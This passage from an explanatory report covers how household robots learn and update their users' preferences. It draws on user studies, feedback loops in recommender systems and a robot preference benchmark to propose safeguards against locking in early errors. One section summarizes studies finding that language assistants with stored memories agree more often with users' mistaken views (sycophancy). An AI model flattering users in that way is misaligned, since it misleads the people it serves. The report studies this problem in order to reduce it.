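Users' satisfaction can also differ from the robot's performance. In the packing study, people were more satisfied with what the robot had learned from the voice program in the protection task, the only task in which the program had not clearly matched the expert. *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (2022) reports that a robot learned its task faster from preferences than from another teaching method, but users rated the two experiences about the same. A manufacturer that tracks only star ratings could therefore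 miss improvements and hazards.

In the mug example, an assessor would want to measure whether the robot predicts which trip the user picks, whether it keeps the chosen distance on the real desk, and whether the user is content with the coffee service after a few weeks.

### How much users really differ

Studies of 10 to 25 people can show that a method works at all and reveal large effects. If each of 12 people tries two methods, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 0.9 times the standard deviation of that difference across people. A small study that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Small studies are more useful for finding problems, because one person who can't use an interface is enough to show that a problem exists.

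Small samples also tend to leave out the people who most need personalization. If 3% of users have trouble reaching, a study of 12 people drawn at random has a 69% chance of including none of them. The real chance is probably higher, since volunteers have to travel to a laboratory and are often students. They also get 15 to 25 dollars to concentrate for about an hour, which a person waiting for coffee will not do. A single session can't show whether users still answer carefully in the second week, or whether they still want what they asked for.

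In several of these studies, the researchers chose part of the preference themselves, such as avoiding the pan or protecting a fragile object. Their results show how well a robot can recover a known wish, but not how much people's own wishes vary. Dennler and colleagues chose robot signals for their 2025 study partly for this reason. They note that people tend to settle on a small set of effective behaviors in purely functional tasks, but their tastes in signals vary widely.

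The best evidence here about movement comes from Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, who sorted participants' own descriptions of their preferences afterward. Six of the 12 participants shared a general preference about the distance from a person, and the other six described five variations of it. For distance from the stove, seven shared a preference and five had their own variants. With so few people, the true share who hold the general preference about distance from a person could be from 21% to 79%. We also don't know how many participants would have given the same description a week later. Some of the apparent differences between people may exist because each person's answers vary over time, and none of these studies measured the two separately.

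Users seem to differ, but often only in degree. Most probably want more distance from sharper or hotter things but disagree about how much. They differ more where no answer is objectively better, as with the sauces in the feeding study. This supports starting from what other users wanted and using the first questions to ask how much each user wants, while watching for the few people whose needs are the opposite.

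### A plan for the first week

At 27 seconds per question, asking 50 questions about each of three features would take more than an hour. A new owner might put up with a quarter of that, spread over a week. The robot should therefore learn from other users what difference the amount of coffee or the heat of a stove makes, and ask its own user only what it can't learn from them. The following plan takes about 20 requests and 14 minutes.

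| Days | Request | Number | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take a mug with a lid from the robot at different distances | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | "Is there anything I should keep away from or do differently?" | 1 | 1 |
| 2–4 | After a real trip, show where the mug should have passed | 3 | 3 |
| 2–5 | Choose between two clearly different options | 8 | 4 |
| 3–7 | Answer an unusual choice again on another day | Up to 4 | 2 |
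| 7 | Check a short summary of what the robot has learned | 1 | 1 |

The handovers come first because reach is a requirement, and errors about it are the most serious. If the limit of the user's reach is between 15 and 40 centimeters and each handover halves that range, three handovers narrow it to about 3 centimeters. If all three fail, the robot should ask whether it can move the laptop rather than record a preference for short distances.

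The number of corrections follows from what each one saves. Suppose the user takes their time, so that the error of a correction has a standard deviation of 10 centimeters, the same as the spread between users. With three mugs a day and a loss of 0.1 points per centimeter, the expected figures for a month of 90 trips are:

| Corrections so far | Average error | Points lost in a month | Saved by the next correction |
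|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 cm | 72 | 21 |
| 1 | 5.6 cm | 51 | 9 |
| 2 | 4.6 cm | 41 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.0 cm | 36 | 4 |

Suppose each request for a correction annoys the user as much as losing 5 points, which is the loss from five trips at 10 centimeters from the ideal. The robot should then stop asking after the third correction. For the user with the bad shoulder, who loses 2 points per centimeter, even the 26th correction would be worth requesting. Nobody should have to make that many, which is another reason to measure reach directly.

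The eight comparisons cover preferences that don't have a natural number, such as whether the robot should be quick and noisy or slow and quiet, whether it should hand over the mug or set it down, and whether it should announce itself. One of the eight can check the borrowed context by having the user choose between a short and a long route for an empty mug. The options should be clearly different, and the user should always be able to say that there is no difference.

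The robot needs to repeat a question only when the answer is unusual, meaning that few other users chose it. It then asks twice more, on different days. A typical user who slips on 6% of questions has a 39% chance of giving at least one unusual answer by accident in eight questions, but only a 1% chance of giving three or more, so four repeats, enough for two unusual answers, will normally be enough. If the user gives the same unusual answer all three times, the robot shows both options in the room.

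On the last day the robot might report, "I keep a full mug about 25 centimeters from your laptop and take the short way when it's empty." Kotapati and colleagues recommend that voice programs show their interpretation and let people revise it before the robot acts. A summary like this is an easy way to do that for a week of feedback.

The robot should stop asking earlier if the user ignores two requests in a row. It then carries the mug at its current estimate of the right distance, within the same safety limit, and records the questions as unanswered.

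## Updating over months without locking in early errors

After the first week, a robot learns mostly from everyday use, and each update changes what it does next and what it can learn from. Recommender systems, which pick products, films or posts for each user, have learned under similar conditions since the 1990s. They provide the longest record of the benefits of personalization at scale and of how it goes wrong over time.

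### What personalization gains

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports the results of an experiment on 9 million people at the online furniture retailer Wayfair, where Zuber works. For two years, Wayfair switched personalization off for a random group of customers, who saw bestsellers first, while the other group saw products ranked according to their own browsing. People who saw personalized rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Returns are a good measure because they depend on what people think of a chair once it is in their home, not on what caught their eye.

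*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* also analyzes a large randomized experiment at an online retailer, in which personalized rankings led people to search and buy more than bestseller rankings did. The retailer's algorithm gave some weight to profit, but the researchers estimate that customers still benefited substantially.

How much there is to gain depends on how much people differ. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) models products whose value is partly quality, which everyone agrees on, and partly personal taste. If taste has a weight of ρ, then in one version of the model a general ranking gains 1 − ρ, and perfect personalization adds

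√((1 − ρ)² + ρ²) − (1 − ρ)

When taste has a weight of 0.1, the general ranking gains 0.9 and personalization adds only 0.006. When the weight is 0.5, the general ranking gains 0.5 and personalization adds 0.21. A robot therefore has little reason to keep adjusting settings that nearly everyone agrees on, since it could learn an error each time.

### When behavior misleads

Recommenders learn mainly from what people click, watch and buy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it. The guest may have wanted more, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. Even a host who means well can make this mistake, so it does not depend on a profit motive.

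In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and the considered side determines what is good for the user. Each video is worth v points while the user still wants to watch, and the time it takes is worth W points. After each video, the user wants another with probability q. Once they have had enough, further videos are worth nothing to them, but each video has a probability p of triggering the impulse to watch the next one anyway. If these events are independent, a session is worth on average

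(v − W) / (1 − q) − W·p / (1 − p)

The first part is the benefit from the videos the user wanted, and the second is the time lost to the rest. The table uses v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five videos on average.

| Chance of triggering the impulse | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 1 |
| 95% | 24 | −9 |

On a platform that measures only viewing time, the third version will score almost three times as high as the first. In the fourth version, a user who can foresee the result will stay away, so viewing time rises steadily and then suddenly drops to zero.

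A robot that fetches snacks could repeat a host's mistake exactly. When a robot is carrying a mug, a user who is late for a call may push its arm straight across the desk, then say that evening that they prefer a wider route.

One remedy is to combine what people choose with how they rate it afterward. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) give every item a lasting value and an immediate appeal, and assume that people put more weight on lasting value when rating an item than when choosing it. If fruit has a lasting value of 6 and an appeal of 4, and chips have 2 and 9, a user who chooses with a weight of 0.3 on lasting value and 0.7 on appeal takes the chips, which score 6.9 to fruit's 4.6. When the same user rates them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, fruit scores higher, by 5.6 to 3.4. A system with both the choice and the rating can estimate both qualities.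 In simulations and on film ratings, this worked better than relying on choices alone or recommending whatever had the highest lasting value.

Recommending only worthy things fails because people may not choose them. One of the three researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. A robot that brings only fruit has the same problem, because its owner can walk to the kitchen for chips.

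Users can also try to teach the system by refusing what tempts them, but this takes persistence. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models an algorithm that maximizes viewing time. If tempting videos hold a user for ten minutes and useful ones for four, the user has to refuse more than 60% of the tempting ones before offering useful ones produces more viewing time. The user also gives up some immediate enjoyment with each refusal. The effort is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead, and others end up with whatever maximizes viewing time. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, makes steering the algorithm much easier. This is an argument for giving household robots a "not like that" button, so that users can correct a robot without having to refuse the coffee it brings.

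Behavior and stated wishes also differ in real data. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets collected in February 2023 for each of 806 Twitter users: the ten that the platform's algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. Ranking the collected tweets by what users said they wanted to see reduced anger and hostility, although it may have favored tweets that users already agreed with. Asking people what they want corrects some errors but does not guarantee a balanced result.

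### How a feedback loop keeps an error alive

A misread choice would do limited harm if later data corrected it. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the loop that often prevents this. With a film recommender, it works as follows:

1. A user watches a horror film because a friend is visiting.
2. The system records the viewing as data about the user's taste.
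3. The algorithm updates and ranks horror films higher.
4. The user sees more horror films and fewer comedies.
5. The user picks the best of what is on offer, which is now more often a horror film, and the loop starts again.

The system never learns how the user would have reacted to the comedies it stopped showing. The 2025 review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* points out that this also distorts evaluation, because developers may add the same one-sided feedback to their test data.

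Such a loop can strongly amplify chance. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first listener's pick raises that song's expected final share from a half to two thirds. After many listeners, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one song will have more than three quarters of the downloads and a 20% chance that one will have more than 90%.

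Something similar happened with real people in the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman summarizes. Participants chose from a list of unknown artists' songs, ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, but which ones varied widely between identical groups. The songs' quality, measured among people who couldn't see the rankings, was a poor predictor of their success.

When a personalized system is retrained, its earlier recommendations have already shaped the new training data. In simulations, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney and colleagues, 2017) found that training on such data made users behave more alike without a matching gain in how well the items suited them. According to *T-RECS* (2021), which reproduces the simulation, each run lasted 100 steps, and the researchers compared training a recommender once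 after the first 50 steps with retraining it repeatedly. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) used a newer simulator and found that purchases generally became concentrated on fewer items, but whether users became more alike depended on the algorithm.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) explains why a single test can miss the problem. The simulation used purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Simulated users sometimes followed a recommendation and sometimes chose for themselves, and the recommender retrained at regular intervals. At the end of the simulation, users who followed more recommendations could appear to have more varied habits. But when the researchers fixed the share of choices that came from recommendations and tracked users over time,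 variety fell with every algorithm they tried.

Giving each user a separate model doesn't break the feedback loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that this only replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each person. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) adds that poorly served groups generate less data, so their recommendations get even worse. A user who dislikes how the robot brings coffee may simply start fetching it, and the robot then loses the trips it could have learned from. The robot should therefore ask what is wrong when requests suddenly drop.

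### Assistants that remember their users' mistakes

Language assistants increasingly store facts about their users between conversations. This can help the assistants, but it can also make them agree with users who are wrong, which is called sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as sycophancy only when it is inappropriate, because an assistant should accept a true claim or a genuine preference.

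Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations from 38 students, who each brought about 90 everyday questions to a chatbot over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten conflicts in which online readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted the answers that didn't suggest any wrongdoing, first without information about a user and then with a profile distilled from a student's conversations. Other studies used synthetic users or conversations, which made it easier to control what the user got wrong. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, compared giving a model the whole earlier conversation with giving it only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) tested agents that use stored memories when they answer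 and act.

| Study | What the model remembered | Effect on agreement with users' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Profile from two weeks of real conversations | Up 45, 33 and 16 percentage points in three models, no significant change in two |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | One paragraph about a synthetic user | Up 7 points on average over 14 models, with a range from 0.3 to 21.4 |
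| Bensal and colleagues | Notes on a user's mistaken moral view | 41.2%, compared with 5.7% for the full conversation (GPT-5.2) |
| *Beyond Similarity* | Stored beliefs of the user | From 19.3% without memory to roughly 37.5–44.9% with it |

The studies used different tests and definitions, so their effect sizes are not comparable. The effect also varies greatly between models. A profile hardly changed the answers of Claude 4.6 Opus but added 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, so developers can probably avoid much of the effect. Not every profile causes it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found little change when the profile described someone other than the user in the test.

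How the system condenses a conversation seems to matter most. In Jain and colleagues' study, user profiles raised agreement by 45, 33 and 16 points in three models, while full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4. They suspect that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, contributed to the difference. Bensal and colleagues found that memory systems often kept the user's misconception and dropped the assistant's objection to it. With one system, Mem0, the assistant agreed with a mistaken moral view about as often after criticizing it (42.1%) as after supporting it (43.7%), but agreement fell to 6.9% if the user had taken the view back. Replacing the notes with a summary of what both the user and the assistant had said reduced agreement from 41.0% to 12.8%, with no loss in a separate test of factual recall.

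For a robot, agreeing with a user often means obeying a legitimate preference, such as liking the handle on the left. But users can be wrong about facts that affect safety. If a user says that their mug has a spill-proof lid when it doesn't, and the robot remembers this and applies the 5-centimeter limit for such lids, it will carry an open mug past the laptop every morning. The robot should inspect the lid on each trip instead of relying on a remembered claim. *Beyond Similarity* also found that memories biased the parameters of agents' actions, which for a robot could include speed or distance.

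### What carries over to a robot

| | Recommender | Household robot | Consequence for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Many choices from millions of people | A few trips a day for one person | One mistaken event has more influence |
| Bad guess | The user scrolls past it | Coffee may land on a laptop | It should experiment only within safety limits |
| Business motive | Often advertising or sales | Usually neither | It has less reason to exploit impulses but can still misread them |
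| What it observes | Reactions to what it shows | Reactions to what it does | It needs to try alternatives to learn about them |

The last row matters most for updates, because it is how the mug robot ends up recording only close passes.

### An early error that persists

Suppose a user wants the mug to pass 30 centimeters from the laptop. During the first delivery they bump the arm and push the mug right up to the laptop. The robot takes this as a correction to 0 centimeters, and the safety limit raises the distance to 15. The robot gives all corrections equal weight forever. It also treats every trip without a complaint as a tenth of a correction in favor of the distance it used. After m such trips and k genuine corrections to 30 centimeters, its estimate is

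(0.1·m·15 + k·30) / (1 + 0.1·m + k)

At three mugs a day, the number of consecutive corrections the user must make to move the mug out to 25 centimeters grows quickly.

| Time since the mistake | Trips without complaint | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 |
| One week | 21 | 10 |
| One month | 90 | 23 |
| One year | 1,095 | 224 |

After a year, three corrections would move the mug from 15 to 15.3 centimeters. Most people would conclude that the robot ignores corrections and stop making them, and it would then record their silence as further approval. If the user loses 0.1 points for each centimeter from the ideal, this user loses about 1,640 points in the first year because of the bump.

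The robot let one event determine the distance, and it counted its own behavior as evidence of what the user wanted. The rest of the procedure is meant to prevent both errors.

### Limiting what one event can change

The robot should start from the average distance other users wanted, 30 centimeters, and shrink its estimate for each user toward that average. With the earlier figures for clumsy pushes, the robot would then place the mug at 24 centimeters after the bump. If it also treats any correction more than 15 centimeters from its current estimate as if it were exactly 15 away, it would place the mug at 27.

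The cap also slows the robot down when the user means a large correction. Suppose a user has a mug with a lid and wants it at 5 centimeters. They carefully show the robot this distance on three different days, so each correction counts as much as the population average. The estimate falls to 14 centimeters with the cap and to 11 without it. That delay seems acceptable, particularly if the robot has measured the user's reach directly and doesn't need to infer it from corrections. The cap should apply to a whole day's corrections together, since they often share a cause.

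Updates should also happen slowly. Nguyen and colleagues describe a fast loop, in which the robot acts with fixed settings, and a slow loop, in which it uses hours or months of experience to propose new settings and adopts them only if they lie within a permitted region. The mug robot could collect corrections during the day and update at night, after checking that the new distance respects the 15-centimeter limit and any requests from other people in the home. It can still obey "farther away, please" immediately for the current trip.

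### Letting old evidence fade

Users' preferences change, so a correction from three years ago should count for less than one from last week. The usual method is to give evidence a half-life, the time it takes to lose half its weight. The table shows the effect for a user who makes one careful correction a month, with a random error of 10 centimeters.

| Half-life | Typical error from noisy corrections | Corrections until the robot has made half of a needed change |
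|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9.5 cm | 1 |
| 1 month | 5.8 cm | 1 |
| 6 months | 2.4 cm | 6 |
| 2 years | 1.2 cm | 24 |

With a half-life of a week, the robot effectively remembers only the latest correction, including any mistake in it. Korganbekova and Zuber tested a similarly short memory by retraining Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of each customer's browsing, as a browser's privacy rules might require. Its predictions became almost 50% less accurate, and in their simulation the benefit to a customer fell from $25 to $18. However, *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) lists reliance on outdated information about users among the risks of assistants with persistent memory. A half-life of six months seems a reasonable start for the mug.

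However, fading can harm users with unusual needs. Suppose the user with the bad shoulder has shown the robot three times that the mug should pass at 15 centimeters, so the robot uses 19. If the user then says nothing for two years, a half-life of six months will fade that evidence until the population average dominates. The mug will move back out to 28 centimeters, which is about 18 points worse for this user on every trip. The robot should therefore let unconfirmed evidence fade but keep acting on a confirmed need. As the confirmation gets older, the robot should become more likely to ask whether the user still has that need, without changing the mug's distance.

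### Changed wishes and drift

A changed wish is a change in what the user wants, perhaps because their shoulder has healed. Drift is a gradual change in the robot's settings or measurements that the user didn't ask for. Nguyen and colleagues list shifting user needs and drifting sensors among the reasons a robot must keep adapting, but the two require different responses.

To check whether a user's wish has changed, the robot can compare the last three corrections with its estimate from before them. With a half-life of six months and careful corrections, a difference of more than about 12 centimeters would occur by chance only 5% of the time. A robot that gets one correction a month and runs this test every quarter will raise a false alarm about once in five years. An alarm only leads the robot to ask the user a question, so this is rare enough not to annoy anyone. The test will miss a change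 of 5 centimeters, but most users lose only half a point per trip from that.

| What the robot notices | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections in a new direction on several days | Changed wish | Confirm it and start a new record |
| The same corrections, but only on weekday mornings | The user is in a hurry then | Ask whether mornings should be different |
| The setting has crept 5 cm from the last confirmed value | Drift in what the robot has learned | Return to the confirmed value and ask |
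| The mug passes closer than planned | Drift in the camera or arm | Recalibrate and leave the preference alone |

To detect gradual drift in a setting, the robot should keep the last value the user explicitly confirmed and compare new values with it. Comparing them with last week's value would miss a shift of a few millimeters a week.

A harder case is when the robot itself changes what the user wants. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes the same loop for language models, which learn from people's preferences while influencing them. After a year with the mug at 20 centimeters, a user who originally wanted 30 may say that 20 is fine. They may have come to like it, or they may have forgotten the alternative. The robot can make a few deliveries at 30 centimeters and then ask which distance the user prefers. If the answer is still 20, the robot should accept it, but should not treat it as proof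 that 20 was right in the first place.

### Exploring safely and rechecking

These trial deliveries are a form of exploration, which *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* recommends especially when a system is uncertain about what a user wants. Each of the robot's trials must stay within the shared safety limit and the user's measured reach, and respect the requests of other people in the home. The robot should also announce each trial, for example by saying, "I'll take a wider route today. Tell me if you prefer it." If it doesn't ask, it will learn little from the trial, because a user's silence isn't evidence of what they prefer.

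The designer can calculate how often to recheck a preference. Let k be the cost of one recheck in points, λ the number of times a year the wish changes without the user mentioning it, and c the points lost per year while the robot is wrong. If the robot rechecks every T years, it takes T/2 years on average to notice a change, so the yearly cost is

k/T + λ·c·T/2

This is lowest at

T = √(2k / (λ·c))

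The table assumes one unmentioned change every two years, three mugs a day and 5 points of annoyance per question. The two distances also assume that each change is 10 centimeters and that each trial trip misses the user's ideal by 10 centimeters.

| Preference | Loss per trip after a change | Cost of a recheck | Best interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, typical user | 1 point | 6 points | 54 days |
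| Distance, user with the bad shoulder | 20 points | 25 points | 25 days |
| Which way the handle faces | 0.05 points | 5 points | 7 months |

The interval depends on the square root of these guesses, so a guess that is off by a factor of four changes the interval only by a factor of two. In practice the robot can often wait longer, because many users will complain without being asked and the robot can detect failed handovers itself. Important rechecks should take place on the real desk, where misleading clips can't affect the answer.

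### Showing, storing and undoing what the robot has learned

Users can only correct errors they know about. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* calls for letting users see and delete what an assistant retains. For a robot, this means extending the first week's summary into a list that the user can open at any time, with the reason for each entry.

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Setting | 27 cm from an open laptop |
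| When it applies | Full mug, this desk |
| Evidence | One push toward the laptop, on the first day |
| Doubts | Sudden movement, possibly an accident |
| Last confirmed by the user | Never |
| Previous setting | 30 cm |

The notes include a line for doubts because Bensal and colleagues found that memory systems lose the objections. A note containing only "user likes the mug close to the laptop" would record one doubtful push as a fact about the person. Dated records also help when someone misremembers. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants go along with memories that they never stored. If a guest tells the robot that it always carries coffee along the edge of the laptop, the robot can check its records before believing the guest.

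The robot should keep such records separate from its main neural network. If it retrains the network on every correction, the influence of one push spreads over millions of numbers, and nobody can remove it cleanly. If it stores the corrections themselves and calculates the distance from them, it can delete one and recalculate. Nguyen and colleagues report that developers increasingly adapt robots after release with small, reversible modules and leave the main network unchanged. They also note that a robot in a changing environment has to forget some things. Reversible storage makes forgetting safer, because the robot can restore an old preference if the user's shoulder trouble returns.

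Deleting a record should also remove its effects elsewhere. If the manufacturer has used a recorded push to estimate what other users want, it should leave that push out of the next estimate. Undoing a preference must never undo a safety limit, so the limits should be stored separately, where no household command can change them.

### The same error, corrected

With these rules, the user who bumped the arm has a different experience.

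| Day | What happens | Mug passes at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user bumps the arm, and the robot caps the correction | 27 cm |
| 2–4 | When asked, the user shows three times that the mug should pass at about 30 cm | 29 cm |
| 7 | The user sees the push in the summary and deletes it | 30 cm |
| 61 | The robot announces a trial at 20 cm, and the user prefers the usual route | 30 cm |

If the user had ignored every request and never opened the summary, the mug would have stayed at about 27 centimeters at first, with a penalty of 0.3 points a trip instead of 1.5. With a half-life of six months, the push would have lost three quarters of its weight after a year, and the mug would have moved back to 29 centimeters.

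## Testing a personalized robot before and after release

A robot that passes every test at the factory may behave differently after a year with its owner. An assessor therefore has to test how the robot learns as well as how it behaves on the day of sale. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend following a robot's performance as it changes instead of testing one fixed version, but they found no benchmark designed for this. The following procedure would cover the main risks:

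1. Test ordinary chores without any personal preferences.
2. State preferences in words and check whether the robot follows them.
3. Let simulated users teach the robot, including some with unusual needs.
4. Insert known errors into their feedback and measure the effect.
5. Test the safety layer with a policy that steers toward the laptop, using the number of trials worked out for choosing between policies.
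6. Release the robot to a few homes, then to more, and repeat the earlier steps after every update to the shared software.

### Three separate scores

At each step, the assessor should measure separately whether the robot completes the task, does it the way the user wants, and stays within the safety limits. Suppose one robot delivers 60 of 100 mugs, all at the right distance. A second delivers all 100, but only 60 at the right distance. A third does the same as the second but also breaks the 15-centimeter limit on three trips. If the assessor counts only deliveries that satisfied the user, all three robots score 60%, even though the first needs a better grip, the second needs to learn the user's preferred distance better, and the third should not be on sale.

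The safety score has to include failed deliveries, since a robot that drops the mug on the laptop has not completed the task.

### What LIBERO-PeRM measures

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures whether a robot completes a task separately from whether it satisfies the user's preferences. It uses a simulated robot arm and 37 preferences of three types. Motion preferences concern the path, such as keeping away from the stove. Skill preferences concern handling, such as picking up a mug by its handle. User profiles affect what the robot chooses, such as a coaster for someone who wants to protect the table. The benchmark has 312 tasks, including some with no preference, for comparison.

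| Suite | Tasks | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| SinglePref | 100 | Following one preference |
| PrefScale | 100 | Learning from more examples, and transfer to new tasks and layouts |
| PrefCompose | 64 | Following two preferences at once |
| PrefConflict | 48 | Preferences that contradict each other or the task |
| ComprePref | Reuses the others | Inferring a preference from context, such as a mug fresh from the microwave |

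The success rate is the share of attempts that complete the task. For satisfaction, each attempt gets a label d of 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and the score over N attempts is

satisfaction = (1/N) · Σ (success × d)

where success is 1 or 0. An attempt that fails the task therefore adds nothing, however well it followed the preference.

Li and colleagues first tested six vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into robot movements, without training them on the preferences.

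| Model | Success, no preference | Motion: success | Motion: satisfaction | Skill: success | Skill: satisfaction | Profile: both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 24.4 | 100 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91.2 | 70.0 | 7.3 | 64.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 20.7 | 76.9 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| π0-fast | 86.9 | 80.0 | 27.6 | 73.1 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| UniVLA | 80.8 | 90.0 | 10.2 | 71.8 | 3.6 | 0 |
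| SmolVLA | 60.0 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best model, π0.5, completed nearly every motion and skill task, but its successful attempts earned an average label of only 1/4. It did the chore and mostly ignored the preference. (The paper also gives overall satisfaction scores. For four of the six models, including π0.5, these are higher than all three category scores, so they can't be averages of them.)

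### Where trained models still fail

Training π0.5 on demonstrations of the preferences raised its overall satisfaction score to 82.5% on familiar tasks and layouts. The score fell to 28.4% with the same tasks and preferences in an unfamiliar layout. For a fixed total number of demonstrations, spreading them across more layouts helped more than recording more of them in each layout. A manufacturer should therefore record demonstrations with mugs on many different desks.

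The order of training also mattered. When Li and colleagues trained the model on ordinary tasks first and preferences afterward, it completed only 52.3% of tasks that involved no preference. Training on both together raised that to 91.0%, but the success rate on motion preferences was 66.9%, compared with 90.0% after training on preferences alone. A robot that learns its user's preferences after sale also learns them last, so the assessor should retest it on ordinary chores after an update.

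Combining preferences was harder still. A model that had learned two preferences separately satisfied both together in 25.0% of attempts. Another model had learned one preference alone and the two as a pair. When asked for only the other preference, it completed 37.5% of the tasks and never satisfied that preference. Similarly, if a robot learned to carry a mug "wide and slow" as a pair, it might be unable to go slowly by the short route.

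When two preferences contradicted each other, preference satisfaction was 47.8%, even though Li and colleagues counted only the preference the robot had satisfied better. When a preference contradicted the task, the robot completed the task in 33.3% of attempts, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. A robot gets no credit on the benchmark for noticing the conflict and asking the user, which is usually what a household robot should do.

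LIBERO-PeRM tests whether a robot can follow a correct instruction. Its users never make mistakes, and it has no separate safety score. One of its skill preferences is to throw an object instead of placing it, which would spill a full mug. Fifteen people rated the preferences fairly plausible, at 8.35 out of 10 on average, but the study involved no real robots or long-term users.

### Inserting errors on purpose

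To measure amplification, the assessor can run two copies of the robot with the same simulated user and the same random events. One copy receives a genuine correction, and the other receives a false one instead. Any later difference between the copies comes from the false correction. The assessor records how far the mug moves, how long the difference lasts and how many genuine corrections it takes to undo it.

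Take a user who wants the mug at 30 centimeters, which is also the population average. The false correction is a push to 0, and the user then corrects the robot to exactly 30 centimeters once a week. If the population average counts as much as m corrections, the gap between the two estimates after k genuine corrections is

gap = 30 / (m + 1 + k)

The value of m is 0 without shrinkage and 4 with the earlier figures for clumsy pushes. The table also includes a robot that treats any correction more than 15 centimeters from its current estimate as if it were 15 centimeters away. The user loses 0.1 points per centimeter on each of 21 trips a week.

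| Robot | Mug moves by | Corrections until within 2 cm | Points lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 15 cm | 14 | 173 |
| Shrinkage | 6 cm | 10 | 74 |
| Shrinkage and cap | 3 cm | 3 | 16 |

Shrinkage reduces the size of the error much more than its duration. At one correction a week, the error still takes ten weeks to fade, so a test that measured only the first trip would make shrinkage look better than it is.

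The assessor should log the robot's internal estimate as well as the mug's position, because the safety limit can hide part of the error. Without shrinkage, the false push lowers the estimate to 0, but the safety limit stops the mug at 15 centimeters. The first genuine correction raises the estimate to 15, so the mug doesn't move. A real user might then conclude that correcting the robot is useless.

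A single false push is the easiest case. Other errors test other parts of the design.

| Inserted error | What a good robot does |
|---|---|
| Three wrong taps within ten seconds | Changes no more than after one tap |
| Every answer about video clips reversed | Checks on the real desk before making a lasting change |
| A claim that an open mug has a lid | Inspects the mug and keeps the 15 cm limit |
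| A child's request for half a meter of clearance | Drops the request after a day unless an adult renews it |
| One false push, then a month without comment | Needs no more corrections than on the first day |

The last row shows the lock-in test, in which the robot that counted silence as approval needed 5 corrections right after the error and 23 a month later.

### Users who are unusual but consistent

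A robot that always carried the mug at 30 centimeters would get a perfect score on the false push test, because no feedback could change the height. To give such a robot a failing score, the assessor needs simulated users who want something unusual and ask for it consistently.

One of them could be the user with the bad shoulder, who needs a lidded mug at 5 centimeters and pushes the arm to exactly that position every time. A robot without shrinkage gets there after one push, and the robot that ignores everyone never does. With shrinkage, the robot needs 16 pushes to come within 5 centimeters of the target, and with the cap it needs 21.

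The single push makes the robot without shrinkage look better than it is, since real pushes miss by about 20 centimeters. That robot would need 16 real pushes to reduce its typical error to 5 centimeters. But someone who can't reach their coffee shouldn't have to make 16 pushes, or 21. A robot with both protections should pass by measuring reach directly, with the same test handovers as in the first week.

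The assessor should require the robot to pass with each unusual user. If 97 of 100 simulated users want 30 centimeters, a robot that uses 30 centimeters for everyone satisfies 97% of them without personalizing at all. The test group should also include a user who answers at random, to check that the robot doesn't build a personal policy from those answers.

### What an average satisfaction score hides

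After release, manufacturers will probably look at star ratings, which can rise even when some users can no longer use the robot. Suppose that 970 of 1,000 users rate the robot 4.6 stars, and the 30 who need the close route rate it 4.0. An update makes the usual route slightly smoother but drops the exceptions. The 970 now rate the robot 4.7 and the 30 rate it 1.0, so the average rises from 4.58 to 4.59. If the 30 stop using and rating the robot, the average rises to 4.70.

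A manufacturer should therefore also report how many users' ratings fell by a star or more, how many users stopped using the robot, and how well it serves users with confirmed unusual needs. Ratings reveal little about rare accidents.

### Releasing in stages

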